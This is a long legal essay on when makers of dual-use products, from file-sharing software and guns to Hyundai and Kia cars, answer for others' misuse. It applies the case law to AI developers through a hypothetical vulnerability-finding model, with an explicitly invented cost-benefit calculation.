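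There was plenty of evidence of intent. Both companies had tried to attract users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that the record industry was suing. In one draft advertisement, StreamCast mentioned that a court might shut Napster down and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", which he considered good publicity. The companies also helped users who wrote in with questions about playing pirated films. Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned their money from advertising that became more valuable as people copied more. Souter thought that neither the missing filters nor the business model would have been enough alone, but that they strengthened the other evidence.

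StreamCast's draft advertisement counted as evidence whether or not the company ever ran it. A company's messages to its customers are useful evidence because they show its purpose, and internal documents can show that too.

The idea had already appeared in *Kalem v Harper Brothers* (1911). A company had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold the reels, which buyers could lawfully have watched in private. The Court held the company liable because it had advertised the reels for public showings, and so "not only expected but invoked" the infringement.

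*Grokster* left open how much lawful use a product needs to keep its legal protection. The studios wanted the Court to say that a product used mostly for infringement loses that protection even without evidence that its maker intended the infringement, but the justices declined to decide. Two companies could therefore release identical programs that do identical harm to musicians, and only the one whose emails revealed its intent would clearly be liable. Defenders of the intent view accept this result because they judge a company by what it was trying to do. A critic will answer that the rule mostly teaches companies to keep their intent out of their emails.

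### Social media and a terrorist attack

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, that their algorithms recommended ISIS videos, and that they had removed far too little of the group's content.

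The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Nobody alleged that the killer had planned the attack on these platforms or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. Their algorithms matched all kinds of content to the users likely to watch it. The family's remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to act, but the family could point to no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers who use its service for crime. The justices reasoned that such a duty could make a phone company an accomplice to any crime its customers discussed.

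The Court weighs knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff who can show little of one needs to show more of the other. A company that gave heavy, specific help to a particular crime could be liable on weaker evidence of its state of mind. Anyone who aids a wrong also answers for other wrongs that foreseeably come with it. A developer that joined in a theft from a hospital could therefore have to pay for the wrecked machines too, if it could have foreseen the wreckage. In a separate opinion quoted by the law firm Akerman, Justice Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects".

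### What Congress gave the gun industry

During the 1990s American cities and others sued gun companies over the cost of gun violence. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. It bars civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm that results when somebody else criminally or unlawfully misuses them. The main exceptions are these:

- A seller can still be liable for negligent entrustment of a gun to an unfit buyer.
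- A maker or seller can be liable if it knowingly broke a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns, and the violation was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm.
- A maker can be liable for a defect in a gun, but generally not if the person who fired it was deliberately committing a crime.
- A buyer can sue over a broken contract or warranty.

The list contains no general exception for carelessness. A victim cannot sue a gun maker simply for failing to take reasonable precautions against criminals.

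The exception for knowing violations has produced the two best-known cases. After a gunman murdered twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, families of nine of the dead sued the companies behind his Bushmaster rifle. In *Soto v Bushmaster* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected their argument that selling such a rifle to civilians at all was negligent entrustment. But it ruled by four votes to three that they could argue the companies had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by promoting the rifle for violent assaults on other people. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. In 2022 the insurers of Remington, which had owned the Bushmaster brand, settled for $73 million, so no jury decided whether the advertising had contributed to the massacre.

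In *Soto*, the families did not have to prove that Bushmaster wanted anyone to attack a school, because the alleged violation was the company's own advertising. This distinguishes the case from *Grokster*, although the two are sometimes grouped together because marketing was central to both.

### Mexico and the gun makers

Mexico has a single gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year. The Mexican government estimates that 70 to 90 percent of the guns its police recover at crime scenes came from the United States, Howe reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*. In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a wholesaler for billions of dollars. Because the 2005 Act ruled out a plain negligence claim, Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. That conduct would have fallen within the Act's exception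 for knowing violations of the gun laws.

An appeals court let the case proceed, but the Supreme Court voted 9–0 to stop it in *Smith & Wesson v Estados Unidos Mexicanos* on 5 June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion, which deals with three sets of allegations.

Mexico mainly alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew to be crooked and imposed no controls on how dealers sold their guns. Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the makers knew it. She also found it plausible that the makers could do more to find those dealers and cut off their supply. But the makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico named neither a crooked dealer nor a single illegal sale. By Mexico's own account, the makers treated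 good and bad dealers alike, whereas Direct Sales had given its worst customer special discounts.

Mexico objected to the design of military-style rifles and to serial numbers that criminals can file off. Kagan replied that these rifles are widely legal and that many ordinary people buy them. The AR-15 is the most popular rifle in the country. Federal law does not require a serial number that resists filing, and a maker's failure to add one does not show that it has joined forces with criminals.

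Mexico's marketing allegations concerned guns with Spanish names or images from Mexican history, which it said the cartels wanted. The makers answered that such guns may also appeal to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans". Kagan would not infer a criminal purpose from a design that honest customers might also like.

Her general rule is that a merchant is not liable for crimes committed with his goods merely because he knows some buyers will commit them. He is liable only if he takes steps to "promote" the crime and "make it his own", a phrase from the appeals court's opinion in *Falcone* 85 years earlier.

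The gun makers owed their victory to two rules. The first, from the general law of aiding and abetting, is that a company is not an accomplice just because it knows that some people further down the supply chain break the law. That rule would also protect a seller of sugar or software. The second, which Congress enacted only for guns, prevented Mexico from suing for negligence instead. Without the Act, Mexico could have argued that the makers took too little care over distribution, without having to prove that they wanted to arm a cartel. Mexico might still have lost, since some courts were already protecting gun makers from such claims. The Supreme Court had no occasion to consider negligence, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, and it also did not decide whether the makers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands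 v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

After the ruling, Smith & Wesson's lawyer, Noel Francisco, told reporters, "We are not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product" (Bloomberg Law, *Gunmakers Shielded From Mexico Lawsuit, Supreme Court Rules*). This is almost exactly the toolmaker principle, and it roughly describes his client's legal position, but much of the protection comes from an Act of Congress. AI developers have no equivalent, so a bill like Illinois SB 3444 would help them considerably. Justice Jackson thought the Act reflected a decision that legislatures, not courts, should regulate guns. She left open whether the same business practices might amount to aiding and abetting in a case outside the Act.

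### Cox and the word "only"

In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox, an American internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with polite requests and could end in disconnection. In those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because it knew which accounts were infringing and kept them connected to protect its revenue.

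On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service was "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox met neither test, because it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and its internet service had substantial lawful uses.

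Ochoa points out that the word "only" is the new part. For more than fifty years, the appeals courts had also held liable anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new limit. She found no such limit in *Sony* or *Grokster*, and she thought the ordinary law of aiding and abetting should still apply to copyright. Under that law, a court can sometimes infer intent from a defendant's knowledge, if the defendant acted while substantially certain of the result. She thought Cox lacked that certainty because it knew that a particular household's connection had been used to infringe but not who had used it, and some of its connections served whole universities and hospitals.

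She also warned about the effect on internet providers' incentives. Congress had offered providers protection from copyright suits if, among other things, they adopted a reasonable policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, Sotomayor thought that providers would now face no realistic possibility of secondary liability, whatever they knew about infringement or did in response. If so, they have little reason to qualify for the protection.

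Ochoa sides with Sotomayor, and his best argument concerns the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further dealings with a buyer after selling a recorder, while Cox served the same subscribers every month and received notices about particular accounts. The majority applied a rule for products to a service without discussing the difference. Open weights differ from a hosted model in the same way, so anyone who wants to apply *Cox* to AI will have to defend using a rule for products to govern services.

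People will certainly try to apply the decision to AI. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann can imagine lawyers citing it in disputes over AI systems that go wrong, and the law firm Knobbe Martens sees possible implications for generative AI services.

### Three ways to sell a flaw-finding model

A hospital's engineer can use the model that finds flaws in software to make repairs, and a thief can use it to break in. Under the intent view, whether the developer answers for the break-in depends a great deal on how it sells the model.

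Suppose first that the developer advertises on a criminal forum that its model is good at breaking into hospitals that are slow to install security updates. By the reasoning in *Grokster*, the engineer's honest use is no defence. The second hospital would still have to prove that someone used the model to break in, and in an aiding-and-abetting claim it would have to connect the developer's help to that crime. Even without the advertisement, an internal plan to win customers from a criminal hacking service that the police had just closed would be nearly as good evidence of intent, as would proof that support staff taught a customer to avoid detection.

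Suppose the developer advertises only to hospital security teams, and the thief buys access anyway. Under the intent view, the developer is not responsible for the misuse, even if it expected a few thieves among its customers. A slogan about finding flaws that nobody else can find will also attract thieves, but Kagan's treatment of the guns with Spanish-language names suggests that courts will infer little from a message with an obvious innocent audience. The advertising has to be sincere, though, and would not help the developer if its sales forecasts made sense only with criminals as the main customers.

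A developer that says nothing about security at all is in Sony's position. The model has a substantial lawful use, so a court cannot presume a bad purpose from its abilities, and the lack of a filter is not enough to prove one. (Whether special training for break-ins could make a model "tailored" to them is a harder matter, because Thomas's definition depends on what a service can be used for, and not on what its maker was aiming at.)

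The silent developer is in a worse position once it learns of misuse. Suppose it hosts the model and its monitoring shows that one account is attacking hospitals. If it closes the account, it is safe. If it offers the account a bulk discount, it is in the same position as Direct Sales. If it does nothing and keeps collecting the fee, the result depends on the type of wrong. Thomas's rule in *Cox* would protect it if the wrong were copyright infringement. For a break-in, a court would more likely apply the law of aiding and abetting, where the developer's certainty matters under Sotomayor's approach. An account that belongs to one customer with a verified identity leaves much less doubt about who is using it than a household internet connection does. The help is also greater than in *Taamneh*, since a model that writes the break-in program contributes more to the crime than a website that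 carries a video.

A rule based on intent may give developers a reason not to monitor their customers, because a company that never looks is less likely to learn of misuse. The cases weaken that incentive a little. Cox's warnings to subscribers counted in its favour, while StreamCast looked worse because it had blocked outsiders who tried to monitor infringement on its network. In patent law, a company that deliberately avoids confirming what it strongly suspects counts as knowing it, under the 2011 decision *Global-Tech v SEB*. Recklessness alone does not count, so a developer that merely neglects to check is fairly safe under this view.

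### The claim these cases leave open

*Falcone* and *Direct Sales* were conspiracy prosecutions. *Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* concern copyright, *Taamneh* concerns aiding and abetting under a terrorism statute, and *Smith & Wesson* applies aiding-and-abetting law within an immunity statute for the gun industry. Even secondary liability does not always require intent. In trademark law, Ochoa notes, a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. He expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that standard.

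None of these decisions settles an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't require intent to harm. If the second hospital sues for negligence, it can concede that the developer was appalled by the theft. The officers in *Dorset Yacht* did not want anyone to damage a yacht, and a man who lends his car to a drunk does not want a crash, but both can still be liable.

The law has good reason to require proof of a bad purpose for secondary liability, which treats the helper as a party to the wrong itself. Direct Sales was convicted of a crime, and Cox nearly had to pay just under $100,000 for each of some 10,000 works, in damages that did not depend on the record companies' actual losses. A court should be slow to impose that kind of liability on a company that merely knew of its customers' misuse. The case for requiring proof of a bad purpose is much weaker in negligence, where a defendant pays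 for the harm its own carelessness caused.

Developers can reply that *Taamneh* would give them little protection if victims could relabel every failed aiding-and-abetting claim as negligence, and courts may refuse to recognise a duty of care for that reason. Developers are also likely to quote the Court's remark that the Alassaf family had identified no duty to cut off criminal customers. That remark gives them limited support, because the justices were describing what the family had failed to show, and they added that even if such a duty existed, breaking it would not have made the companies accomplices. Whether an AI developer owes such a duty to a hospital it has never dealt with is a question for the law of negligence.

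## The view that makers must guard against foreseeable misuse

Before 1916 the second hospital would probably have lost at once, because it had bought nothing from the developer. Until a case about a car changed the rule that year, American courts generally let an injured person sue only whoever had sold them the product, with exceptions for a few obvious dangers such as poison.

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the weakness by inspecting it. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson, remarking that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. If a maker "is negligent, where danger is to be foreseen, a liability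 will follow", wrote Judge Benjamin Cardozo. After the ruling, Sharkey explains, even a pedestrian injured by a defective car could sue its manufacturer.

Nobody had misused the car in MacPherson v. Buick, so the case removes only the defence that the victim had not bought the product from the maker. Later car cases went further and support the view that a maker must guard against misuse it can foresee. This is a problem for defenders of the toolmaker principle, because the car is their favourite example.

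### Pontoons and steering columns

In the early 1960s a driver died when another car struck his Chevrolet station wagon from the side and the side caved in. His widow argued that General Motors should have given the car a frame with side rails. In *Evans v General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against her. The judges held that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even though General Motors could foresee them. They reasoned that General Motors could also foresee people driving its cars into water, but no one was suggesting it had a duty to fit them with pontoons.

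Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in a Chevrolet Corvair, whose steering shaft extended forward past the front tyres. The impact drove the steering column back into his head. General Motors again argued that its cars were not made for collisions. In *Larsen v General Motors* (1968), a different federal appeals court held that collisions are a frequent and inevitable part of normal driving, so a manufacturer must use reasonable care to make its cars tolerably safe in one. General Motors would be liable only for the harm the steering column caused beyond what Larsen would have suffered in a better-designed car.

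Other courts followed *Larsen*, and in 1977 the Chicago court overruled *Evans*. A developer today that points to its terms of use, which forbid hacking, makes much the same argument General Motors made in *Evans*. The terms show what the developer intended, but not that it took reasonable care to guard against misuse it could foresee.

Under *Larsen*, car makers answer for misuse only to a limited extent. A maker whose fuel tank bursts in a modest crash generally can't escape liability by blaming the drunk driver who caused it. But the person suing is usually someone who was in the badly designed car. A cyclist hit by the same driver can't rely on *Larsen*, because no change to the crumple zones would have saved him.

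### What makes a design defective

MacPherson's wheel had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it came out worse than its maker intended. The Corvair's steering column was built as its engineers had designed it, so Larsen had to argue that the design itself was faulty, which lawyers call a design defect.

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability gives a test for whether a maker should have guarded against a foreseeable misuse. The claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at acceptable cost, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted this demanding test in full, but most compare a design's risks and benefits in some way.

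The alternative must keep what is useful about the product. A car that cannot exceed ten miles an hour would save thousands of lives, but no court would call it a reasonable alternative to an ordinary car. A model that refuses all questions about software flaws would fail for the same reason, since the hospital's engineer could not use it either. The hospital would do better to propose the same model with a filter that stops it from writing break-in programs for unverified customers. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but a claimant suing for ordinary negligence would make nearly the same argument by naming a precaution the developer should have taken.

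Sharkey thinks a developer cannot always avoid this by selling only the model and leaving applications to others, as Ng's motor maker does. Courts have held component makers liable for defects in their components. In *Air & Liquid Systems v DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that manufacturers could have a duty to warn sailors about asbestos in parts that others had added to the manufacturers' equipment. Sharkey suggests that an image generator's maker might likewise have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining the model on images of child abuse. This stretches *DeVries* considerably, because the duty in that case applied to equipment that needed the added part, and an image generator doesn't need the abusive images.

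### Cars that a USB cable could start

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its authorised key. Between 2011 and 2022 Hyundai and Kia sold 25 models in the United States without one, according to a 2025 order of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*, reports that the same models had immobilisers as standard in Canada. In 2020 a method of starting the cars with a screwdriver and a USB cable spread on social media. In 2022 thieves took more than 7,000 Hyundais and Kias in Chicago, a number the Illinois Attorney General's Office puts at a tenth of all the Kias registered in the city.

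Cities, insurers and injured people sued. Unlike Larsen, they were asking the makers to answer for deliberate crime.

The makers had a decent case. They had sold these cars since 2011 without any such wave of thefts, so they could say that the videos caused it. The federal standard on theft protection did not require an immobiliser, and the federal safety regulator declined to order a recall, tracing the danger to what unauthorised drivers did after breaking open the steering column. (The point about the videos is weaker for cars that the makers built after seeing them.)

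Some judges agreed that the thief's act broke the causal link between the makers and the harm. A stolen Kia fleeing the police hit Angela Fox's car and severely injured her. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed her claim in *Fox v. Kia America, Inc* (2024). *Kia Theft Lawsuit Appeal Successful in Matthew Moshi Case* quotes the ruling, which held that the theft and the reckless driving were an intervening cause that broke the chain. Another Ohio judge accepted the same argument in the case over Moshi's death, but an appeals court overturned that decision. A federal judge in Missouri held that Hyundai had no duty to protect a woman from a shooting by car thieves.

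The appeals courts have ruled more favorably for the victims. On 16 September 2025 the Sixth Circuit, whose territory includes Ohio, revived two plaintiffs' injury and death claims. It concluded that the maker could have foreseen that leaving out a common anti-theft device for ten years would lead to more thefts and more danger to bystanders. The law firm Stites & Harbison, in *Automakers Potentially Liable for Stolen Cars*, calls this the first time that car makers have faced potential liability for damage by joyriding thieves. In California, Judge James Selna had already found in November 2023 that insurers seeking to recover more than $1 billion had adequately argued that the thefts were foreseeable (Insurance Journal, 2023).

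The Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025) contains the reasoning that matters most for AI. Hyundai and Kia argued that they had no special relationship with the cities, and so no duty to protect them from criminals. Two of the three judges replied that the cities were asking the makers to take ordinary care in their own design, manufacturing and distribution, not to protect them from criminals, and that the makers owed them this care under Wisconsin and Ohio law. A developer would face the same reply if it told the hospital that it had no duty to stop thieves.

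The decision has weaknesses as an authority. The court designated it non-precedential, and Judge Bridget Bade dissented, arguing that federal law overrides these claims because the anti-theft standard deliberately leaves the choice of device to manufacturers. Earlier the same month, Selna had held that Ohio's product liability statute barred negligence claims by five Ohio cities (Patti, 2025, *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*), though he let them rewrite their complaint.

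New York's law was less clear, so the Ninth Circuit asked the state's highest court whether the makers owed the New York cities a duty of reasonable care. That court agreed to answer, and in February 2026 the Chamber of Commerce and its allies urged it to rule that they did not. The case settled on 3 April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which ended the best chance of a clear ruling.

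Settlements have changed the cars more than judgments have. In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia reached an agreement with Washington's attorney general and 35 others. The companies promised to put immobilisers in every future vehicle they sell in the United States and to provide free metal ignition guards for existing ones, the Washington State Attorney General's Office announced. They estimate that the guards could cost over $500 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). A month later, the Ninth Circuit upheld a separate $145 million settlement with owners (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*).

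On 14 September 2026 the same court revived claims by about 200 insurers against the Korean parent companies, though Santiago makes clear that it ruled only on whether an American court could hear the case. Ten days later Kansas City settled for an undisclosed sum as part of a wider national agreement (KSHB, *Kansas City, Missouri, to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention*, 2026). All these rulings decided whether claims could go forward, not whether the makers had been careless.

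### Two gun cases that went the other way

New York's highest court had last faced a question like the cities' in 2001, in *Hamilton v Beretta*. Relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing and distribution, arguing that the manufacturers should have supervised their dealers and kept guns out of the illegal market. A federal jury found several manufacturers careless and ordered three of them to pay. A federal appeals court then asked the New York court what state law required, and the New York judges unanimously held that the manufacturers had owed these victims no duty.

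The court gave several reasons. Nobody alleged that the guns were defective, and the court said that, "if anything, the problem is that they work too well." A gun passed from the maker through a wholesaler and a shop, and often other hands, before a criminal fired it. Anyone in the state might become a victim, so the duty would have had almost no limit. The plaintiffs had also not shown that particular groups of dealers supplied a disproportionate share of crime guns, so the court was unsure that better supervision would have saved anybody.

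In 1993 a gunman killed eight people and wounded six at a San Francisco law firm, using weapons that included two semi-automatic pistols made by Navegar. In *Merrill v Navegar* (2001), the victims argued that Navegar should never have sold such a gun to the general public. The California Supreme Court ruled for Navegar by five votes to one. A state statute barred courts from finding a gun defective on the ground that its dangers outweighed its benefits, and the majority thought the victims were making that argument and calling it negligence. California repealed the statute the next year, so *Merrill* is little guide to how judges would rule without it.

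The clearest difference between the guns and the stolen cars is the precaution on offer. An immobiliser is cheap, the makers already fitted it in Canada, and it never stops an owner with a key from driving to work. The victims in *Merrill* wanted the product off the market, and those in *Hamilton* could not prove that their proposed controls would have worked. But guns as such are not the explanation. In 2002 Ohio's supreme court let Cincinnati sue gun makers for negligence, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that decision in the Hyundai case. (Congress's 2005 Act now blocks most suits of that sort.)

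A developer that hosts its model has trouble using *Hamilton*'s first reason, because there may be no wholesaler or shop between it and the thief. It can much more easily use the reason about unlimited victims, since a flaw-finding model could be used to hurt anyone with a computer. A publisher of open weights can use both reasons.

### A calculation with invented figures

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote a formula for reasonable care in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, *United States v Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

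B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Hand used P for the probability of the accident itself, but when a precaution lowers that probability without eliminating it, only the reduction counts. Juries seldom see the formula, and judges usually just tell them to decide what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is still the clearest way to see what the parties disagree about.

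Suppose a filter on the flaw-finding model would cost $5 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $2 billion attack on hospitals from 1% to 0.6%. The filter would cut the expected harm from $20 million a year to $12 million. A developer that declines to add it is refusing to spend $5 million a year to save other people $8 million, and looks negligent.

If the filter also stops honest engineers from finding and repairing flaws, and that lost work is worth $6 million a year, the filter's total cost is $11 million. That is more than the $8 million it saves, so a careful developer would leave it out.

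The hospital's lawyers could instead of that filter propose that the developer check customers' identities and let verified engineers through. If the check cost $6 million a year, lost only $1 million of legitimate use and reduced the risk as much as the filter, omitting it would look negligent again.

| Precaution | Running cost | Legitimate use lost | Total cost | Expected harm avoided | Does omitting it look negligent? |
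|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, ignoring lost use | $5m | not counted | $5m | $8m | Yes |
| Filter, counting lost use | $5m | $6m | $11m | $8m | No |
| Identity check | $6m | $1m | $7m | $8m | Yes |

Whether any real safeguard performs like the one in the third row is a technical question, but the figures show why the developer and the hospital would fight so hard over the value of honest use. Most of that $6 million might never appear in the developer's accounts. When an engineer repairs a widely used program, every hospital that runs it is safer, including those that never paid for the model. A court that looked only at the developer's lost fees would miss this externalised benefit, and the people who would lose it, unlike the injured hospital, are not in court.

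The probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation. With these figures, the filter is worth adding if it cuts the yearly risk by more than 0.25 percentage points, or 0.55 if lost use is counted. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe that precisely for a technology a few years old. In practice, a court would probably look at what other companies do instead. The immobilisers were such strong evidence because other companies used them, and a developer that omits a safeguard all its main rivals use will be in a similar position.

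A careless developer might still win, because the hospital must prove on the balance of probabilities that the filter would have prevented the attack. The filter would have prevented only four attacks in every ten, so on these numbers alone the attack would probably have happened anyway. The hospital would need evidence about its own attack, such as a record showing that the thief typed the sort of request that the filter blocks. The developer may hold that record if the model is hosted, but with open weights quite possibly nobody does.

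### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI have wanted to replace negligence, usually with a form of strict liability or products liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis of tort law for foundation models.

Much of his case for the duty to take reasonable care rests on its breadth. Products liability generally depends on someone selling or distributing a product, so it may not cover a developer that lets thieves steal its model, runs a dangerous model inside the company or gives weights away. The duty to take reasonable care covers all of these. It also covers carelessly entrusting a very dangerous model to someone, even if the model has no defect. The same foundation model can tutor students and write software, and he thinks narrower doctrines are a bad fit for something with such varied uses.

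Total immunity for misuse is also too broad. It would protect a developer that ignored a cheap and obvious precaution as well as one that took every precaution it could. Ordinary negligence law already applies to activities that pose foreseeable risks of injury, so complete immunity would be an exception. Ramakrishnan describes advance regulation of foundation models as "anemic", which leaves tort law as the main legal check on how companies build and release them. Ball's immunity is easier to defend because the developer has to accept audits in exchange.

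But the duty may need tailoring, because dual-use tools can also benefit people who neither make nor buy them. Ramakrishnan worries that heavy liability could suppress "widely beneficial defensive tools", which would harm people who are not parties to any lawsuit. He makes this argument most strongly against strict liability. A duty to withhold anything that a thief could use would take the flaw-finding model away from hospitals. A judge could instead define a narrower duty, such as checking who is asking for the most dangerous functions or acting on clear signs of an attack. The Restatement's comment on car and gun shops already lets judges weigh policy in this way.

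Ramakrishnan would also widen developers' duty, requiring them to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. Negligence law seldom compensates purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent may now have no claim against anyone. When a model plainly malfunctions, he would also let a jury infer carelessness from its behaviour alone.

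These proposals are mainly about models that go wrong on their own, but they could matter in cases of misuse. The novice thief, for example, asked for money and got a program that also wrecked the hospital's machines. If the wrecking counts as a malfunction, the hospital could get its case to a jury without first finding out how the developer trained the model. The developer would answer that the model was following a criminal's instructions, and that the thief is still responsible for a break-in that does unexpected damage.

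### The reward for not looking

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model is good at hacking, and the developer releases it anyway. If a criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will ask for the test report, which wouldn't exist if the developer had never run the tests. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage companies from investigating the risks of their models and from disclosing what they find. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse", because the public relies on these same companies to discover the dangers.

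Under negligence law, a maker must foresee what a reasonable maker would have foreseen, and failing to test can itself be careless. But this is hard to prove. The hospital has to show that a reasonable developer would have run a particular test and that the test would have revealed the danger, when the developer knows far more about the model than anyone outside. Proof was easy with the stolen cars because everyone could see that the Canadian models had immobilisers.

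Sharkey expects liability to have the opposite effect. She calls it "information-forcing" and points to medicines, where lawsuits have uncovered hazards that regulators missed and given companies a reason to disclose risks promptly. Lawsuits work well there alongside American laws that require drug companies to run trials before a sale and watch for side effects afterwards, so the companies can't protect themselves from lawsuits by staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan's fear is more plausible where nobody has to test. The two disagree less about policy. Sharkey also wants review before release combined with lawsuits afterwards, and Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or credible outside experts must check that developers are investigating.

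### Software under the EU's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a point that remains uncertain in American law. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. They don't cover free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside any commercial activity.

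A claimant under the directive must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account. The preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse in concentration by a machine operator or the behaviour of children. A thief breaking into a hospital is very different from both examples. Under the directive, a company's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage, but the claimant must first show that the product was defective.

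Under the directive, a company also gains less from staying ignorant than it does under American negligence law. It can plead that nobody could have discovered the defect, but courts judge this by the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not by what the company knew. Once the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the company fails to comply.

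Even so, the second hospital could not recover the cost of its wrecked machines under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured by the machines' failure could sue, but to win she would have to persuade a court that a model able to help a thief so much was less safe than she was entitled to expect.

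## The view that makers should pay for severe misuse however careful they were

A developer can take every precaution that negligence law demands and still sell a model that somebody uses to attack hospitals. In the invented figures for the flaw-finding model, a 0.6% yearly chance of a $2 billion attack remained even after the developer checked customers' identities. If that attack happens, a developer that made the checks owes nothing, and the hospitals bear any losses they cannot recover from the thief.

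Supporters of strict liability for severe misuse think the developer should pay whether or not it did anything wrong. They argue that a company that profits from creating a danger should pay for the harm that results, and that it can spread the cost over its customers.

### Attackers who cannot pay

Suppose an attacker who owns $100,000 uses a product to do $1 billion of harm. If the victims find him and win everything he has, they recover one ten-thousandth of their loss. A lawsuit would hardly deter him, because he would lose the same $100,000 for doing a tenth of the damage. Prison may deter him, but it doesn't compensate the victims.

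Economists call a person who can't pay the damages he owes judgment-proof. If everyone could pay and could bargain easily, it would matter less whom the law made liable, because people could shift the cost by contract. A gun shop that had to pay for shootings could make its customers buy insurance, and insurers would charge risky customers more or turn them away. If the law instead ordered gun owners to insure themselves, someone who stole a gun would ignore the order, and the shop he stole it from would have no more reason to invest in locks than a laptop shop has. Making the shop liable for shootings with stolen guns would give it a reason to invest more.

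On this view, the seller of a product that lets people do far more harm than they could pay for should in effect insure everyone else against them. The attacker remains liable up to the value of his assets, and the seller pays the rest and builds the expected cost into the product's price. Anyone who accepts this for AI seems bound to accept it for guns, and some defenders do. They add that a product is too dangerous to sell if its seller cannot cover such harm.

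Weil, who also wants strict liability for AI, is more hesitant about applying it to guns, partly because no safeguard can separate their good uses from their bad ones. He adds that Congress could ban a particular rifle if it thought the rifle did more harm than good.

### Blasting and the SUV

Weil's main argument starts from a gap in negligence law. If a driver runs somebody over in an SUV, a court will ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to be just as narrow about AI, asking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

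Under strict liability, the company has to answer that question for itself before release, so a court doesn't have to. Weil thinks this is a particular advantage while experts disagree so widely about the danger. Regulators have to settle on an estimate of the risk before they can write rules, but a company that believes its model is harmless can release it, expecting to pay nothing, and will have to pay if it is wrong.

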